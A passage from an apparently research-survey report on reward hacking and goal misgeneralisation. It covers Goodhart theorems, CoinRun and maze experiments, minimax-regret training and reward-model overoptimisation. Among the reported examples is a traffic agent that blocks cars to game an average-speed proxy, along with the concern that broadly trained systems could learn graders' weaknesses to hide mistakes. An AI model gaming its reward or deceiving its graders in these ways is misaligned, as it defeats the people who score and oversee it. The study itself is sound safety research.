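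If there is only a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. One way to find it is to change the true reward gradually until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point they tie, and the proxy still puts no pair in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. But the first proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic every day earns a daily proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the attic and kitchen on nine days out of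 ten, and nothing on the tenth, earns an average of 0.9 and 1.8. The proxy ranks the first routine higher, although the second is worth nearly twice as much to the owner.

This theorem still applies when an agent is trained on a broad range of situations, because a thousand tasks count as one large environment whose starting state determines the task. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when treated as a proxy for broad human values, and therefore that rewards must encode broad values or risk being hacked. They suspect that encoding these values may be intractable. However, a reward that covers half of what people value is also hackable, and the theorem does not show that it is safer than one that covers a tenth.

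The definition is also very strict, because it counts any reversal, however slight and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so a dishwashing reward that ranks this outcome too low does little harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts as reward hacking only cases where optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking under this less strict definition.

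Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, note that theorems about misspecified objectives typically do not separate disappointing outcomes from catastrophic ones. They suggest comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. To distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from a disaster, they add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. On this measure, an agent is catastrophic to the extent that it undoes what people have already achieved.

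### Proxies that leave something out

Designers often measure only part of what they want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes that people care about and a robot whose proxy includes only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot must eventually give up some of one to get more of another.

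Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also eventually led to a loss.

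Their main theorem shows that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough will push true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit but the resources it requires do not dwindle away. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

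The proof starts with any utility level $u$ and the state that has the highest proxy score among all possible states with utility of at least $u$. From that state, the robot can still reduce an omitted attribute slightly to increase one that the proxy includes. This gives a higher score than any state with utility of at least $u$ can reach, so a robot that keeps raising its score must end up with utility below $u$.

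This theorem concerns the breadth of what is rewarded, and it applies whether the proxy omits one attribute or all but one. But the size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the recommendation example, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the proxy is the sum of the attributes it includes. If the proxy includes $J$ attributes, full optimisation then leaves a true utility of $10\sqrt{J}$, which rises from 10 for one attribute to 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Without such a floor, the loss from omitting a single attribute can exceed everything the robot gains.

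Training across varied situations can also help if the scores for different tasks omit different things. If one coding task's score ignores security and another's ignores readability, and the same working habits affect both tasks, the total reward covers both security and readability. If every task's score omits the same thing, that shared error remains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that repeatedly changing a narrow proxy can work better than using a broader one that never changes. Suppose the robot leaves every omitted attribute untouched, and people keep giving it a new proxy made of just two attributes, the one where extra resources would currently do the most good and the one where they would do the least. Under some further conditions on the shape of utility and costs, the world then converges to the best possible state. But this requires people to know what matters most at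 each step, and a robot that has no side effects and does not resist correction. If the robot may waste resources freely, the only plan guaranteed to avoid loss is to switch it off immediately.

### The geometry of Goodharting

Training on a proxy can improve results at first and then make them worse. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explain why in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using the same setting as Skalse and his co-authors. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. They measure a proxy's error by the angle between its direction and the true reward's, ignoring differences that no policy could affect.

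Training is then roughly a walk through the solid in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. A hiker who wants to go north, but whose faulty compass sends her north-east, makes progress northwards until she meets a wall that runs slightly south of east. If she follows the wall eastwards, she still gains ground to the north-east but loses ground to the north. In the same way, a policy improves on both rewards until it reaches a face of the solid, such as the point where it can't take some action any less often. The policy has to turn at each new face, and any turn may cause the true reward to fall. This is more likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger. It also becomes more likely as training continues, because the policy meets faces along which it can make less and less progress on the proxy.

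This picture leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. Training should stop when the gain in proxy return, per unit of change in the visit counts, falls below $\sin\theta$ times the rate available away from any face. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the initial rate. No true reward within the angle can have fallen up to that point, but at least one will fall if training continues.

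Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it often stopped training that would have continued to help. The average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type of environment. The guarantee also no longer holds if the designer underestimates the angle.

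The number of states had no significant effect on the size of the fall, so enlarging the environment does not by itself reduce the fall. Whether more tasks reduce the angle between the proxy and the true reward depends on how the system learns them. Suppose each task's proxy contains an independent error that is as large as the true reward and unrelated to it, which gives an angle of 45 degrees. If the system can learn separate behaviour for each of 16 such tasks, the angle stays at 45 degrees, because the true reward and the error grow by the same factor. If a single disposition governs its behaviour in all 16 tasks, the true rewards add up to 16 times their original size, while the errors partly cancel and grow only fourfold, so the angle shrinks to about 14 degrees.

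A small error in the reward can lead an agent to ignore its goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy matches the true reward except that it also rewards a useful intermediate state, at one-twentieth of the reward for the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, but it can stay in the intermediate state and collect the smaller reward repeatedly. If the goal gives a reward of 100 and requires about 1,000 idle steps, pursuing it yields roughly 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 5. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore never pursues the goal. This mistake could easily recur across tasks, since money, information and approval are useful for almost any goal, and a grader who overvalues one of them in one task may do so in all of them.

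### Rare but enormous errors

Engineers use RLHF's drift penalty partly to keep a language model producing outputs that the reward model can score reliably. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether that penalty is enough. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error in its score. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. A bell curve is *light-tailed*.

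If the errors make the starting model's scores heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. However high the target score and however small the drift allowed, as long as it is above zero, some policy reaches the target within that limit. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy can have almost no more true value than the starting model. The paper calls this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The proof constructs a model that behaves normally except that it very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the starting model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and the new model does so with probability $10/t$. This change adds at least 10 to the average score whatever the value of $t$, but the drift it causes falls from about 0.16 units at $t = 1{,}000$ to only about 0.0003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the starting model's scores instead followed a bell curve of width one,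 the same change at $t = 1{,}000$ would cause about 5,000 units of drift, because the starting model would almost never produce such scores.

The opposite result holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. In that case, weakening the penalty lets true value grow without bound, provided it has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues obtained similar results, under slightly stronger assumptions, for a process that keeps answers scoring above a threshold. The danger therefore does not come only from how RLHF measures drift.

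Whether the proxy's errors are independent of true value matters as much as whether they are heavy-tailed. In one of their examples, true value follows a bell curve, and the proxy is correct on average at every level of true value. It scores very good and very bad answers perfectly and makes errors only on middling ones. If those errors are large enough, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers whose errors raised their scores. As the score threshold for selection rises, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to zero, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed.

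Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. The larger had 7 billion parameters, and its scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were close to a bell curve. An automated search for inputs with extreme scores found none high enough to produce the catastrophic effect. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, at least in those two models, although no search could cover every possible input. Yet other researchers have measured true quality falling as language models train against reward models, which should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true value, for example because the features that earn undeserved scores also make answers worse.

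Training may also not find the catastrophic policies, because they are only one way to score highly. The theorem proves that the drift penalty cannot rule them out. Its implications for broad training depend on whether the extreme errors recur across tasks.

### What breadth can and cannot remove

None of these theorems treats the number of training tasks as a variable, but the two arithmetic examples below do. Both examples are original to this report and use invented numbers.

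The first concerns goal misgeneralisation. Suppose that training discards any goal that recommends a wrong action, and that a certain wrong goal recommends the right action in 90% of environments. It survives training in one environment with probability 0.9. It survives 50 independent environments with probability

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005.$$

If 1,000 such goals were possible at the start, about 900 would survive the narrow training and about five would survive the broad training.

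This calculation assumes that the environments are independent. If the 50 environments fall into five groups, and a wrong goal that works in one environment works throughout its group, the survival probability is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The varied levels of CoinRun were related in this way. One way to try to find environments where rival goals conflict is minimax-regret training, which seeks out environments where an agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve.

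Now suppose the rival goal is the one Christiano worried about, pleasing a grader who makes the same kind of mistake everywhere. This goal earns full reward in every environment, so it survives any number of them with probability 1. If the grader's mistake changes the verdict in 1% of environments, the intended goal survives 50 of them with probability 0.61 and 500 with probability below 0.01. Real training adjusts a system gradually and does not discard a goal after one lost reward, so the intended goal could persist if something else favoured it.

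The second example measures how much a flawed score costs. Suppose that training amounts to choosing the best of 1,000 candidate systems. Each has a disposition, such as how carefully it works, with true value $V$. Its score in role $i$ is

$$U_i = V + S + E_i.$$

$S$ is the candidate's shared error and $E_i$ is its task-specific error in role $i$. Training averages each candidate's scores over $k$ roles and keeps the candidate with the highest average. Let true value, shared error and task-specific error follow independent bell curves around zero, with variances 1, 0.25 and 4. Averaging over $k$ roles divides the variance of the task-specific error by $k$ and leaves the shared error unchanged.

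The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average. True value contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its share of the variance, so the winner's expected true value is

$$\frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 4/k}}.$$

| Roles | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4.86 | 2.16 |
| 16 | 3.97 | 2.65 |
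| 100 | 3.68 | 2.85 |
| No limit | 3.62 | 2.90 |

With an error-free score, the winner's true value would be 3.24. Going from one role to 16 almost doubles the winner's true value and makes its score much less misleading. Adding more roles helps little, and the shared error keeps the true value at least 0.34 below 3.24 however many are added.

If the two error variances are swapped, the benefit almost disappears. With a shared variance of 4 and a task-specific variance of 0.25, one role again gives 1.41, but unlimited roles give only 1.45. The value of breadth therefore depends on which kind of error is larger, and a designer can't learn this from the scores in a single role.

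Broad training also takes more compute, since scoring 1,000 candidates in 16 roles requires 16,000 evaluations. With the same compute, a narrow process could score 16,000 candidates in one role. Its winner would have an expected true value of about 1.7, which is still well below that of the broader process's winner in this example.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If the task-specific errors in any two roles have a correlation of 0.25, the limit as the number of roles grows falls from 2.90 to 2.16, because the correlated part behaves like shared error. Many apparently separate graders could have correlated errors, for example if they are all language models trained on similar text. Errors that depend on true value can do even more damage, as Kwa and his co-authors found with middling answers.

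The example also assumes that errors have thin tails. Suppose instead that the chance of a task-specific error above $x$ falls as $1/x^3$. Averaging over 16 roles makes extreme errors about 256 times rarer, which helps at modest levels of selection. But the average error remains heavy-tailed. With enough candidates, the winner will again be chosen because of one enormous error in one role, and its expected true value will fall towards zero, the average for all candidates. Adding more roles only increases the number of candidates needed for this to happen.

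For current language models, the most doubtful assumption is that the same disposition produces the behaviour in every role. A capable model can tell a coding task from a conversation and behave differently in each. If training can select the best behaviour for each role separately, errors no longer cancel across roles, and the expected true value is 1.41 in each role, however many there are. Broad training then amounts to many narrow training processes inside one system. Whether models learn general dispositions or separate habits is an empirical question, and by this calculation the answer matters a great deal in practice.

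### Skill and knowledge

Two other results support diverse training more directly, but they concern skill and knowledge, not goals. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider a learner that studies $t$ tasks with $n$ examples each, then faces a new task with $m$ examples. All the tasks depend on the same underlying features, such as the shapes and colours in a set of pictures, and each applies its own simple rule to them. The learner works out the features from all the earlier tasks together, then needs to learn only the new rule. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its excess error on the new task is at most

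$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}.$$

$C(\mathcal{H})$ is the complexity of the features, and $C(\mathcal{F})$ is the complexity of a rule. If $C(\mathcal{H})$ is 10,000 and $C(\mathcal{F})$ is 10, a learner with plenty of earlier data needs on the order of 10 new examples, while a learner with no earlier data could need on the order of 10,000.

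The number $\nu$ measures how well the training tasks cover the features. It appears in the bound because training shows only that the learned features work well on average across those tasks. If a hundred training tasks all depend on colour, the learner can be wrong about shape without making any extra mistakes in training. In that case $\nu$ is close to zero, and the bound gives no useful guarantee for a new task that depends on shape.

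The theorem assumes that the tasks share features, that the learner can represent the correct features and rules, and that the inputs come from the same distribution in every task. Moving a language model from answering questions to managing a company violates the last assumption, so the bound does not cover the cases that most concern Ngo and Christiano.

The analysis by Tripuraneni and colleagues also measures error against the process that produced the training labels. If one biased rater labelled every task, diverse training helps the learner predict that rater more accurately. The analysis therefore gives some formal support to Ngo's expectation that general systems can learn new tasks from few examples, but none to the hope that they will learn what the rater should have wanted.

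*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any sufficiently capable agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, a representation of how its environment responds to its actions. The model need not be a separate component, but the agent's internal activity must contain information about the environment, because this activity determines what the agent does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to agents that cannot see everything around them and considers the role of chance.

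A simple case shows why success at many goals requires this knowledge. Suppose a robot is about to push a stiff door ten times and can choose between two goals, "the door opens at most six times" and "the door opens more than six times". To choose well, it needs an estimate of how often a push works. An observer can work out that estimate by changing the number six and watching when the robot switches goals. A robot trained only to push the door doesn't need such an estimate.

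The 2025 paper suggests that researchers could use this result to recover world models from agents and make the agents safer and easier to interpret. The result also supports part of Cotra's argument. If a system's tasks include getting reports past reviewers and code past tests, doing well at enough of them requires knowing how reviewers and tests respond. The theorem applies equally to a system that uses this knowledge to write clearer reports and to one that uses it to hide mistakes.

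## Experiments with game-playing and simulated agents

The experimenter writes both the simulated world and the scoring rule, so they know the true objective exactly and can change the variety of training without changing anything else. Most of the agents below started from random weights, so pretraining cannot explain their behaviour.

### Skill on unseen levels

Researchers used to test most game-playing agents on the same levels the agents had trained on, which made it hard to tell whether an agent had learned a general skill or memorised the levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built the game CoinRun to distinguish the two in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a single coin at the far right. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of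 levels.

The experimenters trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level every time, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels saw each one less often. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by two network designs.

| Training levels | Shallow network, training levels | Shallow network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
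|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Always new | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new levels. The network's design also mattered a great deal, since a deeper network trained on 500 levels did slightly better on new ones than a shallow network trained on 4,000. Agents needed far more variety in another game, where they see only a small patch of a random maze. After training on 16,000 mazes, they still did 12 percentage points worse on new mazes than on old ones, and closing that gap took about 128,000 training mazes.

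*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do about as well on new levels as on old ones. In one variation, the agents played the levels in a fixed order, as in many older benchmarks. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

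DeepMind took this approach much further with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the goals vary as well as the layout. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each agent received a description of its current goal, such as being near a purple cube, and a reward for every moment the goal held. After training on about 700,000 different games, the final generation of agents earned some reward in every held-out test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

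The successor, AdA, had several attempts at an unfamiliar task to discover its hidden rules, such as what happens when two objects touch. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reported that AdA adapted about as quickly as people do, and that a richer range of training tasks improved its adaptation.

These results favour training on a broad range of situations, but they concern skill. XLand's program computed the reward directly from the stated goal, so the proxy and the true objective were the same. The experiments show that agents can pursue combinations of goals they never trained on, which CoinRun could not show, but they did not test what the agents would have done if the program had scored some goals wrongly.

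### The agent that ran past the coin

Cobbe's CoinRun tests also could not distinguish an agent that had learned to get the coin from one that had learned to reach the end of the level. The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so the coin was always at the far right and both agents would have scored the same.

To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the standard game, ten times as many as the most demanding Procgen games had required, and then moved the coin to a random reachable point. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, because the agent earned it only by collecting a coin.

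An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and the agent collected 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random would have collected 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues compared their own agent with a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than that policy would, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

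"Reach the end" is only a rough description of what the agent learned. Its network had two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward lies ahead. During training, the critic's estimates help improve the actor. When the experimenters showed the critic 950 images from the game, its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference. The high estimates appeared to be a response to the wall that the coin had always been next to.

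The experimenters then made the wall permeable. The actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, whereas it would have stopped there if it had shared the critic's preference. The actor and critic had trained together on the same correct reward but learned different wrong goals, so a designer who had looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

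### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was placed elsewhere. In another, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices were consistent with the training reward, because training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered. The preference for colour came from the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others that fit the data equally well.

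The keys-and-chests game is the closest to ordinary work, because the wrong goal, collecting keys, is a useful step towards the right one, opening chests. The agent uses up one key to open each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent routinely went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

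A learner can easily come to treat keys as a goal because it encounters them more often than rewards. This resembles the overvalued intermediate state in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, except that here the mistake came from the agent's learning rather than from the reward.

One remedy is to make failures like these easier to see. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which a person can read as a list of rules. In a small grid world where the goal and the lava never moved, the tree showed that the agent had solved that one layout without learning the general task. This works for a small tree, but the large networks behind today's AI systems have no comparable list of rules.

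### Why a few moved coins were enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels (2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further.

In any level with the coin at the far right, running right and seeking the coin earn the same 10 points, so their total scores remain equal even over a million such levels. In the earlier survival calculation, all these levels would count as one group.

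Suppose that 2% of levels have a moved coin, that an agent running right hits about 55% of moved coins by luck, and that an agent seeking the coin always gets it. The agent running right loses an average of about 4.5 points out of 10 on levels with a moved coin. Averaged over all training levels, the difference is only about 0.09 points, but it always favours seeking the coin. If each attempt takes about as long as it did in Cobbe's experiment, the agent meets a moved coin roughly 30,000 times during training.

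Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. Training with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in that level.

The maze agent's behaviour was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent got better at finding cheese in random places, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that the agent loses little reward by going to the corner when the cheese is only a few squares from it. Varying the cheese's position helps to the extent that it reduces the reward for pursuing the wrong goal, and moving the cheese a short distance may barely reduce that reward.

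These results support Ngo's case for breadth, but the added situations must separate the intended goal from its alternatives. A designer who knows that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level can easily add such situations, but doing so is much harder for a confusion that nobody has thought of.

### Searching for the levels that matter

A training method could search for these situations automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that does this without requiring anyone to specify the wrong goal. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. A CoinRun level with a moved coin is usually distinguishing.

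Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that one level in 1,000 is distinguishing. An agent that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 point on that level and nothing on the others, so its average is at most 0.001 below the best possible. Real training stops short of the best average, and if it stops within 0.01, it may well stop at this agent. The paper's first theorem generalises this example. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the best average, some agent counts as adequately trained and still pursues the wrong goal after release. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it will.

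The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible return on a level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. In *minimax-regret training*, an adversary chooses levels to maximise the regret while the agent learns to minimise it. If an agent that follows the wrong goal fails on only one level in 1,000, the adversary can give it only levels of that kind, so its failures are no longer rare in training.

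The second theorem is that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mix of levels from the same space. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play each one perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of zero has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels. If the agent cannot see the whole level, a similar but weaker bound applies.

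Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, cheese usually lay in the corner of a maze. In the second, it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents given standard training needed a share of about 10% to learn the intended goal in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough for the CoinRun agents is therefore not a general threshold.

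The experimenters compared this with two approximate versions of minimax-regret training. One stores the levels on which the agent has done worst and replays them. The other also makes small edits to those levels to produce similar ones. In the corner game, agents trained with either version learned the right goal with a share of 1%. Agents trained with the editing version learned it at every share above zero in all three games, provided the experimenters supplied the exact best score for each level.

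Designers usually cannot supply the best possible score for every level, because that would require solving them all in advance. The practical substitute was the highest score any version of the agent had reached on that level. In keys and chests, this substitute made the editing version perform worse than standard training. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom scores well there by chance. The highest recorded score therefore stays low, so the level seems to have little room for improvement and the adversary selects other levels.

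The adversary also cannot use levels it cannot reach, so if the starting mix had no distinguishing levels, the method could succeed only if its edits could create some. In a game, an edit that moves the cheese is easy to write. Someone training a coding agent would need edits that produce, for example, a project with a faulty test, and would have to know that such edits were worth allowing.

The most important assumption for imperfect proxies is that the reward stays correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may well have specified the reward badly in those levels. The adversary's search makes an agent follow its given reward more closely, including any mistakes in it. Suppose the scoring program counts a yellow floor tile as cheese. An agent that walks past yellow tiles to reach real cheese may then have high regret, because it could have collected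 the false reward sooner. The adversary would find more levels with yellow tiles, and training on them would remove the behaviour the designers wanted.

### Goals that outlast later training

Training often happens in stages, and a later stage may reward something different from an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of the earlier goals. Their agents learned to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents in the main comparison, 12 had only this stage and 96 had a second stage of equal length with a different object. The experimenters then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 276 pairs of objects tested included colours and shapes the agent had never seen in training.

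The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of pairs, although the agents had never had to choose between two goals during training.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour, whereas Langosco's maze agent had preferred colour. The experiments used different objects, and some features were much easier to learn than others, with the cross the strongest and black the weakest, so neither result should be taken as a rule about what networks learn. Which coincidental feature an agent learns to follow depends on details that a designer would not normally think about.

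The agents still valued in the second stage what they had valued in the first, even when the second stage never rewarded it. Agents trained on a wider range of features later pursued more kinds of object. The order of the stages also mattered. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training adjusts a few hidden values until the agent reliably pursues its current goal.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an agent reliably pursues an object once the values of its colour and shape add up to 10, and that training puts 70% of any increase into shape and 30% into colour. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 7 and "red" is worth 3. If the next goal is a black cross, the shape already provides 7 points, so training adds only the missing 3. This raises "cross" to 9.1 and gives "black" 0.9. The agent still values red more than three times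 as much as black, even though it was trained on the black cross most recently. If it had been trained on the black cross first, it would prefer black.

If this holds more widely, adding varied training after an agent has learned a wrong goal may do less than including the variety from the start. Training does little to change the old goal once that goal earns full reward on the new tasks. Brown and Young compare this with today's AI systems, which are also trained in stages, but they tested only small agents in eight-by-eight mazes. Their second stage rewarded a new object without penalising the old one, so it does not show how well a goal survives training aimed directly against it.

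### More capable agents and flawed rewards

The experiments on coins, cheese and keys all used correct rewards. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking instead. They built flawed rewards for four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and the Atari game Riverraid). They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of the agents' actions and the noise in what they observed.

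More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joined a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop a car on the side road and block the traffic behind it. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway could drive fast, but the cars on the side road did not move.

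As the network grew, behaviour improved on both measures until the agent found the blocking strategy, and then the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and his co-authors call such abrupt changes *phase transitions*. These changes make it dangerous to extrapolate from small agents, because a designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen the proxy and the true objective rise together. The paper proposed that developers look for anomalous behaviour directly, by comparing a new policy with a trusted one.

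Pan and his co-authors varied their agents' capability rather than the breadth of training, but broader training can increase capability. Cobbe's agents did better on new levels after training on more levels, and DeepMind's agents adapted better after richer training. Where the flaw is a shared error, broad training could help an agent find the exploit sooner. None of the experiments with simulated agents described here tested this by varying both the breadth of training and the flaw in the reward.

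### Agents that know only their game

Unlike a person, an agent that starts CoinRun from random weights has no information that coins are for collecting and walls are scenery. Both are patterns of pixels that appear just before a reward. A language model told to collect the coin would have learned what those words mean before its first attempt. It might therefore not need the thousands of moved coins that the small agent needed to learn the goal, so the shares of 2% and 10% are poor guides to how much variety a pretrained system needs.

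The same lack of knowledge makes small agents look safer in other respects. The CoinRun agent could not work out who had written the reward or guess what mistakes that person might have made. Cotra's argument about broad training depends on a model understanding its graders, which an agent could not learn from platform levels, however varied. The absence of such behaviour in these experiments is therefore no evidence against her argument.

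Results from game-playing agents are unusually easy to interpret because the agents know nothing outside their game. They cannot suspect that they are being tested and behave well because of it, so when an agent runs past a moved coin, the experimenter can take that behaviour at face value.

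## Experiments that optimise a language model against one score or several

Nobody can compute the quality of a language model's answer the way a game computes whether an agent has reached a coin. To observe a proxy diverging from the true objective, an experimenter would need people to rate answers throughout training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the people with a large reward model. Others have since used similar designs to test whether optimising against several scores is safer than optimising against one.

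### A reward model in place of people

The "gold" reward model has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and its score serves as the true objective in the experiment. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

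They applied Goodhart pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either way, the answers move away from those the starting model would have given, and *KL divergence* measures how far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

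This divergence is the average, over the answers $y$ that the optimised system gives to a prompt $x$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If the starting model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries and the optimised system gives it every time, the divergence is $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. For best-of-$n$ selection, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000 and 10.0 when $n$ is 60,000.

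### The rise and fall of the gold score

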